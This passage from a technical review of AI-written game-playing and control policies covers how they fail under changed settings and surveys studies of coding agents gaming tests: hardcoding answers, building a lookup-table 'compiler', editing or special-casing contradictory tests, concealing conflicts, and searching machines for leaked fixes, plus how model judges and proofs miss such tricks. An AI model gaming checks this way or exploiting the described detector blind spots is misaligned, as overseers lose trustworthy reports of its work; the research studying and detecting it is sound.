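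The neural networks in the same table are a misleading comparison. Zhang and colleagues state that they trained the BabyAI networks separately for each view size. They don't say so for MiniGrid and StarCraft, but the results strongly suggest it. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z with the normal sight of 9, the three QMIX runs won 6.25% of battles on average, and the reported spread, with 32 battles per run, means that no run won more than 12.5%. With a sight of 5, the average was 31%, and the spread is possible only if one run won 93% and the other two won none. A network that almost always lost with more information would hardly win 93% with less, so these must be newly trained networks.

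The published table thus compares programs tested outside the setting they were developed in with networks trained in the test setting. It doesn't show that networks adapt better to change, and the tests with different rooms and armies include no networks. Other studies have often found that neural agents also fail when their environment changes. Comparing how well the two adapt would require freezing the networks too, at least for the StarCraft tests in which the input format stays the same.

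### One revision without feedback

After each failure, Zhang and colleagues gave the model the old program, the simulator's source code and a description of the new setting, and asked it to revise the program. The model had one attempt. It could only read the code and check its syntax, so it could not run the simulator, see any scores or trajectories, or call the program on made-up observations.

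In MiniGrid, ten of the eleven revised settings reached 100% success, and the remaining one, FourRooms with a 5×5 view, reached 98.7%. No test episode could have influenced the revision, so these scores contain no selection bias. In each of the ten settings with 100% success, three programs together succeeded in all 300 episodes, which puts their average failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.

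The success of such a blind repair suggests that the agent's original program captured how the game worked but contained one identifiable wrong assumption, such as the width of the view or the starting corner. Given what had changed, the model could find that assumption in the text and correct it, whereas a neural network would normally need more training. The difference in cost is smaller than it seems, however, because developing a MiniGrid program from nothing, with access to the source, cost an average of 91 cents.

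In StarCraft, repair was much less reliable. After revision, the program for ten Marines against eleven ran and won 94% of its battles. The same procedure gave win rates of 14% for five against six and 0% for 27 against 30. Those programs no longer crashed, so the model had corrected the format, but their tactics did not suit a battle of a different size, and there was no single wrong line to fix. For 8m_vs_9m with a sight range of 5, the revised program did slightly worse than the original, even though the source code shows that attacks remain legal beyond the sight range.

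Revision also made the program for 8m_vs_9m worse. With a sight range of 15, the original won 98% of its battles and the revised version won 71%. A model prompted to adapt a program will usually change something, and without feedback it has no evidence of whether the change was necessary. Every revised program should be tested again alongside the old version, which should be kept if it does better.

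These experiments also make repair look easier than it would be in practice, because the prompt names the change. Without that information, the first sign may be a drop in the score, or there may be no sign if nobody is measuring it. The MiniGrid programs with the wrong view size returned legal actions throughout but achieved nothing. A reader who sees `size == 136` can ask what happens at 144, but the assumption that everything within range is visible isn't written in any line of the 8m_vs_9m program. It follows from the order of two steps, and a reader would have to know that sight and range can differ to look for it.

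Finally, the repaired program may be hardcoded to its new setting. The model had instructions to adapt the program to one target setting, and a version rewritten for a 5×5 view may depend on the number 5 as much as the old one depended on 7. Zhang and colleagues did not run the repaired programs in the original settings, which would have shown whether the model had generalised the assumption or only replaced it.

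### Putting the variation into development

A refinement loop can also look for hidden assumptions before the final test by varying, during development, conditions that stay the same across seeds. One of Zhang and colleagues' offline cases does this on a small scale. Codex had to steer a point through a maze using only recorded data, so it fitted a simple model of the motion. It compared nine candidate controllers from 2,970 recorded starting points, with the force of each action at its estimated value, 10% weaker and 10% stronger. It judged each controller by its worst result, with penalties for arriving late or passing too close to walls. The winner kept a planning margin of 0.12 units from the walls, compared with 0.08 for a rival. It scored 240 on 100 unseen seeds, while the three programs written for this maze averaged 219. But the three programs differed in many ways, and nobody tested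 any of them in a simulator with altered forces.

Gallego then split the Craftax program into a fixed part, which handles survival and navigation, and a set of rules that pursue a goal. Coding agents wrote a compiler, an ordinary Python program that turns a description of a goal into new rules. A goal might be to reach floor 1, return to the surface, collect six pieces of coal and then reach floor 2 with at least two of them left. The agents developed the compiler on 16 such goals, each with two to four stages. Gallego used eight other goals to choose among candidates and never showed the agents those results. The final test had 48 new goals with up to eight stages, each in 32 new worlds.

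The agents were not allowed to make the compiler's behaviour depend on a goal's name, world seeds or earlier results. Doing so would be the same kind of shortcut as a policy that branches on the seed, but in the compiler. Gallego enforced the ban with automatic checks and by reading the code. He also ran five independent searches and reported all five selected compilers, not only the best. Their success rates ranged from 70.7% to 72.1%.

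| Stages in the goal | Compiled rules | Original rules with resource limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4, as in development | 74.9% | 57.0% |
| 5 to 6 | 71.8% | 34.2% |
| 7 to 8 | 67.2% | 17.4% |

A compiler that had stored solutions for its 16 training goals would have done badly on all three rows. The success rate falls by less than 8 points when the goals double in length, so the agents seem to have written rules that work for a general class of goals. On a subset of 12 goals, the general compilers (69.5%) did about as well as separate searches that knew each goal in advance (65.6%).

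The class is still narrow. The goals cover only the first four floors and four kinds of resource, and one generator produced them all. The fixed part of the program contains a lot of knowledge about Craftax, including the types of block and how creatures move. The goals and worlds varied, but every test used the same version of the game, so a change to the size of the visible map could still stop the program, as it stopped the programs in MiniGrid.

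## Measured special-casing when the feedback is a test suite

Studies of policy code report hundreds of scores but hardly any rates of gaming, while research on ordinary programming does report such rates. A coding agent writes a program, runs visible tests, reads the failures and revises, which is a refinement loop with tests in place of episodes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, describes code fitted to visible tests as branching on the names of test data, sample inputs and expected strings. The equivalent in game-playing code would be a branch on the first frame.

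### Visible and held-out tests in SpecBench

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had agents build 30 whole systems from written specifications. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, which takes about 1,500 lines in the benchmark's own solution, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. A task has 59 visible tests on average, each checking one feature, and 93 held-out tests that combine features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in a single query. The specification already requires these combinations, and each task's own solution passes every test. The measure is

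gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Zhao and colleagues did about 2,000 runs using Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. An outer search procedure repeatedly prompted the agent for a better version and selected which version to build on.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but held-out scores differed widely, so the visible score could not separate good programs from bad ones. Models that do better on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, tended to have smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores, but even the strongest had one. Claude Code's gap was roughly 43 to 48 points under each of three search procedures.

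The gap also grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 points among systems under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, although size explains only about a fifth of the variation. The number of visible tests hardly changed (53 on average for the small systems, 54 for the large ones), so the large systems had about nine times as much code per visible test.

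The most extreme program came from a task to build a compiler for the C language. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. In simplified form, its "compiler" was

```
answer = TABLE[hash(source_text)]
write_program_that_prints(answer)
```

The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search chose the table because it passed more of the visible tests, just as Weng's loop kept the Montezuma route.

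Zhao and colleagues classified the generated programs and found that such exploits were rare. More often, a program's features worked individually but did not share the information they needed to work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, and it contained no stored answers. That is overfitting or unfinished work, so calling the whole gap between visible and held-out results reward hacking overstates the amount of cheating.

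Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a different test suite from this benchmark's. The compiler passed 97.8% of the benchmark's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most of the difference came from faulty C programs that it accepted but should have rejected, and its own test suite had never tested for this. A gap of about 15 points can therefore arise without any attempt to pass the benchmark's tests.

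Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap on one database task from 35 to 9 points but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap either.

### Tests that contradict the specification

A gap between a model's scores on two test suites can reflect both cheating and weak engineering. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) isolates cheating by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. It uses 349 bug-fixing tasks in real software repositories from SWE-bench and 103 short competition problems from LiveCodeBench. A language model altered the tests in two ways. In one version, it changed a single expected answer so that, for example, a function whose correct output is 4 had to return 5. In the other, it added a test that contradicted an existing one.

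The prompt told agents to stop and report a faulty test instead of fitting the code to it. Any program that passed must therefore have broken the specification. Agents could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the repository tasks with one changed answer, 54% of those with contradictory tests, and only 2.9% of the short problems with one changed answer. Models cheated by editing the tests, returning an object that compares equal to anything, counting calls so that the same input could give different outputs, or special-casing the test input. On repository tasks with one changed answer, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

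Editing the test is the counterpart of environment mutation, and a frozen policy can't do it when its evaluator runs in a separate process. The policy can still special-case and count, and the StarCraft program already counts its own steps. Zhong and colleagues found something similar when they made the test files read-only, which stopped agents from editing the tests but not from special-casing. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

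Giving agents repeated feedback by allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on contradictory repository tasks only slightly, from 33% to 38%, and raised the pass rate on unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%. Letting GPT-5 end the task by asking for a human cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

The newest models differ even more from each other. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested each model on 20 impossible coding tasks under six conditions, for 120 episodes per model. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the contradictory test in 238 of their 240 combined episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of its 120 episodes, always by rewriting its solution rather than editing the test file. It clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 19 of those 103. But when given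 200 written dilemmas about whether to take a shortcut, GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut, so a model's stated choices do not reliably predict the code it will write.

### Instructions against cheating

Anthropic (2026) lists reward hacking among the subjects of the alignment assessment in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Two secondary summaries of later system cards give rates from Anthropic's tests on impossible coding tasks. The web page *Reward Hacking* covers Claude Mythos Preview, and the website All Things How covers Claude Opus 4.7. For the later Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no new concerning alignment properties, but this is a broad judgement, not a rate of special-casing.

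*BAITBENCH* (2026) is closer to refinement on returns because the feedback is a numerical score. Agents revise a solution to a machine-learning task against a public score, and each task contains a planted shortcut that they are free to ignore. One version of the prompt included a rule about valid solutions. Two model judges decided that 57.1% of runs had improved the score illegitimately. The rate ranged from 20.8% for the Kimi agent to 76.1% for Claude Opus.

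The table compares looser and stricter prompts in these studies.

| Test | Model | Looser prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory tests, short problems (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Contradictory tests, real repositories (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Contradictory tests, real repositories (Zhong and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Anthropic's impossible tasks (All Things How) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
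| Anthropic's impossible tasks (*Reward Hacking*) | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Anthropic's impossible tasks (All Things How) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Planted shortcuts (*BAITBENCH*) | GPT-5.4 | 62% | 38% |
| Planted shortcuts (*BAITBENCH*) | Claude Opus | 79% | 73% |
| Planted shortcuts (*BAITBENCH*) | DeepSeek | 51% | 59% |

Instructions usually reduce cheating, but the effect ranges from nearly eliminating it to none at all. DeepSeek's rate rose, though within the margin of error. The stricter prompt nearly stopped GPT-5 from cheating on short problems but lowered its rate by only 12 percentage points on real repositories, so a prompt that works in a small trial may do much less in the real task.

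Without an instruction, the special-casing rate was 45% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. With one, it fell from 37.5% for Opus 4.6 to 12.5% for Opus 4.7. The newer model seems to follow the instruction better but still have the same underlying tendency. The percentages for Anthropic's tests are all multiples of 2.5, which would fit a sample of only 40 attempts. If the sample was that small, the instruction's effect on Opus 4.6, a drop from 45% to 37.5%, is three attempts and could easily be chance, but the drop from 37.5% to 12.5% between the two models probably isn't.

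### Wrong feedback and abandoned programs

An agent can also start with a correct program and then break it. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 184 programming problems. Each problem had a few public tests, and the researchers swapped the expected outputs of two of them. After each attempt, the model saw one public test that its program had failed, either a correct test or a swapped one. Hidden tests, all correct, measured whether the program worked.

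The table gives the percentage of programs that passed the hidden tests. The last two rows show versions of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, that Chen and colleagues trained with their own method.

| Model | First program | After one round of feedback | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on correct feedback | 47.0 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
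| Qwen3 8B, trained on correct and wrong feedback | 47.7 | 50.6 | 50.5 |

GPT-5 tended to break its program after a wrong test and repair it after a correct one, so its score went up and down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it improved from round to round on the original tests.

Some of the damage was special-casing. In a task to recognise prime numbers, a swapped test claimed that 0 is prime, and the next version of the program contained

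```
if n == 0: return True
```

For most models, however, the most common failure was what Chen and colleagues call semantic drift, in which the program starts to solve a different problem. In one puzzle, a shopper can steal goods only while the cashier is busy. A swapped test gave 0 as the expected total where the shopper should have paid 111, and the model added a rule that lets the shopper skip the checkout. This change doesn't hardcode an answer, and the model may have made it in good faith after concluding that it had misread the task.

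Training raised or lowered these rates, depending on the feedback. Chen and colleagues counted changes that made a program pass a swapped test and used a model to classify them. Qwen3 8B produced 229 such changes, including 73 cases of hardcoding. After two stages of training on ordinary test results, it produced 855, including 435 cases of hardcoding. When the second stage also included wrong feedback, it produced 85, including 15 cases of hardcoding. Scores on a separate set of problems fell only slightly, from 38.0% to 37.4%. Rewarding a model for passing tests may make it rely on them too much, and including some bad tests in training can correct this, at least in an 8-billion-parameter model.

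### Searching for the known solution

An agent can also pass the tests by finding someone else's answer. Many coding tasks come from real projects whose developers have already fixed the bug, and a careless copy of the project may still contain the fix. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed all such fixes and checked whether models looked for them anyway. The 20 tasks, chosen for difficulty, came from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Eight models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, attempted each task three times without network access.

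Nearly every model searched. They usually began with honest work and, when it stalled, looked for later versions of the project in its history, then in the version-control system's internal storage, and finally on the rest of the machine. At least one model searched in 18 of the 20 tasks. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, two MiniMax models each searched in nine and Kimi K2.7 Code searched in one. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran for comparison, searched in one of the 20 tasks, where it inspected installed packages, which the task reasonably required.

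Gui counts a task if any of three runs contains an attempt, so these figures overstate the rate per run. The definition of an attempt is also broad. Listing the installed software libraries counts as the most severe type, although a programmer might do so for good reasons. Because the environment contained no answers, the study measures only attempts, not successes. Gui interprets the searches as a habit that models learned in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it by varying the training.

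Such searches can succeed in less tightly sealed benchmarks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) compared successive models' passing solutions on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks. The share of passes that involved reward hacking rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The runs did not all have the same access to the network and the project's history, which may explain some of the differences.

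Gui found that more models attempted to cheat on harder tasks, whereas Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible version of a task if the original was easy. The two results are compatible if models search for an answer when they are stuck and special-case when they understand the code well enough to do it quickly.

### From test cases to seeds

A seed corresponds to a test case, and a return to a pass mark. The finding about selection should carry over most directly. The search that kept the lookup-table compiler compared two test scores and took the higher, and a loop that keeps the policy with the highest return does the same with game points.

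Hiding the seed from the program gives little protection, because a policy can recognise the seed from its first frame. The fake compiler likewise recognised each test from its input, without being given the test's name.

Storing the answer is harder in a game, however. A test includes its expected output, so one table entry is enough to pass it. A return measures how well an episode went but doesn't show which moves would have been better, and an episode can require thousands of them. The model has to find a good route by playing or copy one from a trace, and sticky actions can then make that route fail. Memorisation should therefore be less likely in games where a genuine controller is easy to write, such as Pong, and more likely in games like Montezuma's Revenge, where most genuine attempts score nothing.

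Graded scores also make cheating harder to measure. An appendix to *SpecBench* describes earlier experiments by Zhao and colleagues on ten optimisation problems, such as scheduling and packing. Agents saw their scores on a few public instances, and the researchers measured the true result on a larger private set, much like development and held-out seeds. In 46.8% of cases the public score improved but the private score didn't, which Zhao and colleagues label reward hacking.

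Luck could produce much of that figure. In the earlier example of 64 equally good programs, the winner nearly always appears to beat the starting program on the development seeds, but does so only about half the time on fresh seeds. The label would apply to the other half of cases, although no program had stored anything. In the same experiments, on separate tasks that involved speeding up GPU code, the gap between the public and private success rates grew from 26 points at step 10 to 58 points at step 100. Selection bias also grows with the number of candidates, so more search needs more fresh tests, whatever caused the gap.

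The main gap in *SpecBench*, between visible and held-out tests, is a poor guide to performance on new seeds. The held-out tests combine features in ways the visible tests never do, so they are more like a changed environment than a new draw from the same one. The policy-code results fit this reading, since Zhang and colleagues' obstacle programs were perfect on new seeds but usually failed in small rooms with random starting positions.

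Noise could damage a policy as the swapped tests damaged programs in *COBALT*. An unlucky episode gives a true but misleading result, and a model that reads its trace may remove a sound rule because of it. Keeping the best version so far limits the damage, since the older program survives a bad edit. None of these studies has deliberately fed unlucky episodes to a policy loop to measure how often this happens.

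It is also unclear whether the newest Claude models would show the same restraint when refining policy code. In the contradictory tasks, the specification gives the right answer, so special-casing breaks a written instruction and the model can report the conflict. A stored route violates nothing in a prompt that only requests a higher return. Weng's rules restricted information but did not forbid fixed routes. They also included an instruction not to stop when the score levelled off, whereas GPT-5 cheated much less when it had permission to stop. Telling the model that the program must work on any seed might reduce memorisation, but the mixed results in *BAITBENCH* suggest that the effect would depend on the model.

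The hidden-exit game described earlier could directly measure how often models hardcode answers in policy code. Every honest policy succeeds half the time, so with 100 development seeds, the best of 64 honest programs would score about 62 by luck. A score of 80 or more would mean that the program had stored answers, just as passing an impossible test means that a program has broken its specification. Running the game with an ordinary prompt, several models and different kinds of feedback would provide the missing hardcoding rates for policy code and show how often a model reports that the exit can't be predicted.

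## What reading and checking the code catches and misses

Few games limit the score an honest policy can reach, as the hidden-exit game does, so an evaluator who suspects gaming usually has to examine the code. The evaluator can read it, search it for suspicious patterns with a static analyser, ask a language model (a "model judge") whether it games its test, or use a theorem prover to check whether a stated rule holds for every input.

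### Human readers

Readability is a common argument for policy code. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) claims that people can find faults in a readable program before it runs. In its experiments, non-experts were asked to read and edit weak policies, and the paper concluded that people can diagnose and improve such programs by hand. But these readers knew that the policies were weak, while someone reviewing the highest-scoring program from a refinement loop has no such hint.

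Experiments with planted faults use ordinary software. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), participants had up to ten minutes to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. The experimenters inserted faults, labelled some of the code as the output of a fictional AI tool, and tracked the participants' eye movements. No published experiment seems to have planted a seed branch or a memorised route in policy code and counted how many readers found it. User studies of policy code are rare, and *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) suggests this is because participants have to understand both programming and the task.

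Careful reading finds some problems that tests miss. For *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), two PhD students independently inspected changes that language models had written for open-source projects. Some changes passed every test without making the required fix, because the project had no test for it. The students agreed on every change, but they may both have missed the same problems. The evidence on policy code is weaker. Weng's account mentions seed branches in early VizDoom programs, but we don't know how many similar branches a reader would overlook.

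### Pattern searches and restricted languages

A static search can look for the word `seed`, long lists of actions, or comparisons between an observation and an exact number. It takes little compute but flags a lot of legitimate code. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) uses such a search only as a first pass over agents' programs. The model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, is told that most of the search's hits will be false positives and that it needs concrete evidence before reaching a verdict.

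Finding suspicious code doesn't prove that the code raised the score. It may never run, or the program may be good enough to pass without it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) therefore counts a hack as confirmed only if a detector finds a known trick in the code and the program passes the ordinary test but fails a stricter one. The same rule would suit policy code. For example, a stored route would count as gaming only if the score also fell under sticky actions.

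Some gaming is too subtle for a search of this kind. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) used Claude Opus 4.5 to write rules for deciding which items a computer's cache should discard when it is full. In one refinement loop, several programs, including the best, reported using 16 bytes of bookkeeping per item when they used up to 40. The simulator relied on the reported size, so it let in more items than the cache could hold, and the score rose. In ten separate runs of a coding agent, four programs changed internal counters that they were only supposed to read. Nobody had asked for an exploit, and Dwivedula and colleagues treat these as integration bugs. They may have been, but a loop that selects on score favors programs whose errors raise the score, whether or not the errors are deliberate.

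Their solution is to have trusted code keep the records while the model writes only a scoring function in Anvil, a small language without arrays, pointers or unlimited loops. Every valid Anvil program is guaranteed to finish without corrupting memory. That rules out bugs like the memory bug in one of the ten agent-written programs, which testing never triggered. But a valid Anvil program can still contain a threshold that suits one recorded workload, or a chain of `if` statements that acts as a lookup table.

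### Model judges compared with other detectors

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared three automatic detectors on the same programs. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where cheating was easy because the agents could open and edit the tests and the script that ran them. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. One detector flagged programs that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Another flagged any change to the test files. The third was a model judge that read the problem and the final program. People then reviewed 27 cases, mostly ones that a detector had flagged.

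The held-out tests flagged 14 programs. Seven were reward hacks, three used a shortcut that worked only on some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every test, including the held-out ones. The file check mainly caught Gemini deleting the test script after solving the problem. None of the edits the check found had made a failing program pass.

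The table shows the judges' errors on 308 programs written by Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which were reward hacks. Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement.

| Judge | False alarms, clear problems | Misses, clear problems | False alarms, ambiguous problems | Misses, ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
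| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Gabor and colleagues conclude that judges are highly effective in clear cases, and that held-out tests add little. But the sample is very small, since Codex hardcoded answers once on the clear problems and Claude Code three times. A judge that misses half of all such cases would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Reviewers checked only some of the programs that no detector had flagged, so there may be hacks that nobody found.

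GPT-5's errors suggest two difficulties with policy code. Its false alarm on a clear problem was a legitimate program with an adjustable parameter, and nearly every game-playing program has several. Its two misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. The judge did not have the tests, so it could not detect that the program's odd answer matched one of them. Similarly, a judge reading `if first_ball_x == 41` can't identify 41 as the opening column under seed 7 unless it also receives the development episodes. The judge in *Countdown-Code* (2026) does read the visible and hidden tests along with the program, and looks for values copied from the visible ones.

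False alarms become the main problem when gaming is rare. GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1% of the honest programs in *EvilGenie* and missed 2 of the 12 hacks. Gabor and colleagues compare this with a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which GPT-5 missed the same share of hacks but wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest programs. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 policies game their test. A judge with either set of error rates would catch about eight of them. It would also wrongly flag about 10 honest programs at the 1% rate or 46 at the 4.6% rate, so a person would still have to check every flagged program.

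### Newer tests of model judges

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) reports a less favourable result on a larger set, TRACE. The set contains 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, 249 of them harmless. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, and three software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one conversation at a time and 63% when it compared several.

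The paper sometimes describes 63% as the share of hacks found, but the score is a macro F1. This measure combines precision (the share of flagged records that are hacks) with recall (the share of hacks that the judge flags), and averages the result for hacked and harmless records. On TRACE's mix of records, a judge that never flagged anything would score about 33%, and one that flipped a coin would score about 50%. A judge can therefore score low because it flags too few records. Claude Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm when it read records one at a time, but it missed most of the hacks. Only 3.5% of harmless records drew a false alarm from all three of the best judges.

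A refinement loop produces dozens of versions of the same program, so comparing them should be easy. A new branch that coincides with a jump in the score stands out more in such a comparison than in the final program alone. The judges in TRACE also did better when most of the records in a group were harmless, which is probably usual in a refinement loop.

Judges were good at naming mechanical tricks such as special-casing the tests, but poor at naming hacks that depended on context, such as using leaked information. They often accepted a hack when the user had approved it or the agent had openly described it. A judge reading policy code may make the same mistake if a comment gives a plausible reason for a strange constant. Removing the comments before the judge reads the code would be a simple precaution.

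*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small, contrived experiments in which AI reviewers looked for one planted bug in each of several short functions. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending largely on whether the code itself offered a clue. Reviewers always noticed a hardcoded 365, a familiar sign of careless date arithmetic. Another function used the wrong interpolation method for its purpose but was otherwise sound. In all five reviews of that function, the reviewer worried about something else and declared the code correct. A paddle program with the wrong wall position would be a similar case, since 152 looks no more suspicious than 160.

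A judge may find the fault in a program and still approve it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on software changes that looked plausible but were wrong. At its high effort setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong changes, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. The model may have judged that the task didn't require the behaviour in question. Evaluators who read the comments on approved programs as well as the verdicts can find these defects.

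Judges that return a score instead of a verdict need separate calibration for each task. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), judges rated suspicion from 0 to 10, but different judges used different parts of the scale. The researchers therefore set a threshold for each judge in each environment, at the point where 5% of honest programs would be flagged. At that rate, a search of 6,400 candidates, as in Li and colleagues' game-playing system, would produce about 320 false alarms.

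The final code also doesn't show how the agent arrived at it. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), the judge sees the submitted program but not the agent's earlier commands, and a second detection method sometimes disagrees with the judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends the planted shortcuts of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* to 89 command-line tasks, which avoids the need to judge afterwards.

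A review of only the winning policy would miss any failed attempts at gaming in the rejected programs. Gabor and colleagues found hardcoded answers in programs that still failed the visible tests, and *hacktrace* (2026) argues that detectors should learn to recognise attempted shortcuts whether or not they succeed.

### Proofs for 174 steel-rolling controllers

A proof can cover every input, which neither a reader nor a set of test episodes can do. The fullest trial of proofs on refined policy code is in *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026), where language models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote controllers for a simulated steel mill. A hot slab passes between rollers up to 25 times. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. It earns reward for reaching the right temperature and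 crystal size in few passes, and loses reward for overloading the equipment.

The refinement loop scored programs on eight scenarios. The best one averaged 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written controller. Siboni and colleagues then audited 174 of the generated controllers against 11 written rules, using five methods:

- 29 checks of the code's structure, such as whether it can divide by zero or import forbidden modules;
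- interval analysis, which works out the range of possible outputs from the range of inputs;
- the 11 rules themselves, covering safety, sensible trends, responsiveness and consistency;
- proofs by Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution;
- runs on 207 test inputs, for rules that Z3 can't handle.

For a proof, the audit represents each input as an unknown number within a fixed range, such as a thickness between 5 and 110 mm. It translates the controller's arithmetic and branches into formulas and adds the condition that the rule is broken, for example that the controller removes more steel than it should. If Z3 shows that no numbers satisfy both the formulas and this condition, no input in the range can break the rule. Any solution it finds is a counterexample. For rules that compare two situations, the audit translates the controller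 twice and lets one input differ.

Z3 proved that none of the 174 controllers ever breaks three safety rules by rolling the slab thinner than the target, exceeding the mill's limit for one pass, or requesting a negative reduction. Much of this result comes from the interface, because every controller picks from a list of permitted reductions that the simulator provides, and the list already excludes those violations. The proof shows that any choice from the list is safe. The audit took about 0.05 seconds per controller and found no serious errors.

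The best controller nevertheless got stuck in 5 of 42 new scenarios, while the hand-written one finished 40 of them. In one scenario, the controller had to roll a slab from 100 mm to 2 mm. It reached 5.400015 mm, so 3.400015 mm remained. Reductions come in steps of 0.1 mm, and the largest permitted one was 3.4 mm. Simplified, the relevant code was

```
remaining = thickness - target           # 3.400015
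if remaining <= largest_permitted:       # 3.4, so this is false
    return remaining                     # finish in one pass
return thickness * (1 - exp(-0.1))       # about 0.5 mm
```

The condition failed by 0.000015 mm, so the controller requested a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores any reduction below 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same and the controller repeated the request until the passes ran out.

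None of the 11 rules required progress. A controller that does nothing never rolls the slab too thin, so the stalled controller still met the proof's definition of safety. Siboni and colleagues say that one more rule would have caught the fault: if at least 1 mm remains and the mill permits a 1 mm reduction, the controller must request at least 1 mm.

The 2 mm target was also outside the audit's range, which began at 5 mm, but the same fault exists inside that range. Siboni and colleagues report that, with a target of 5 mm, the controller requests a reduction of 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. The simulator would ignore the second request, so the controller would stall there too. This also breaks the audit's rule that a thicker slab should get at least as large a reduction, but none of the 207 test inputs exposed this. Z3 could not check the rule for any controller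 because it could not translate the code that reads the list of permitted reductions.

An earlier version of the audit wrongly proved this rule for 63 controllers, including the best one. When the translator could not handle a line, it kept the variable's old value, so the audit analyzed a controller that always requested zero. Another rule passed for all 174 controllers because the audit compared a fixed formula with itself. Other defects made 22 sound controllers appear to break the rules. Siboni and colleagues fixed these defects before publishing, but found them only because they audited so many controllers. A person checking one program would have had little reason to doubt a successful proof.

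An audit checks only the properties someone has written down. The best controller exceeded the force or torque limit 13 times across 81 scenarios, compared with 4 for the hand-written one. The audit didn't report this because its rules covered the controller's requests, not their effects on the equipment. The rules also didn't check whether a controller treated the eight development scenarios differently from others.

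For Breakout, an auditor could write such a rule by requiring that if the program makes the same move when the ball starts in columns 40 and 42, it also makes that move for column 41. Z3 could find an exception at 41 without any information about seeds, provided the code could be translated into a form it accepts. Random tests would probably miss the exception.

### Which forms of gaming show in the text

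The forms of gaming differ in how easily a reader can see them, and each has a less visible version.

| Form | What a reader can see | A less visible version |
|---|---|---|
| Branch on the seed | A seed number | A comparison with the first observation |
| Open-loop replay | A long list of actions | A few rules that depend on the time step |
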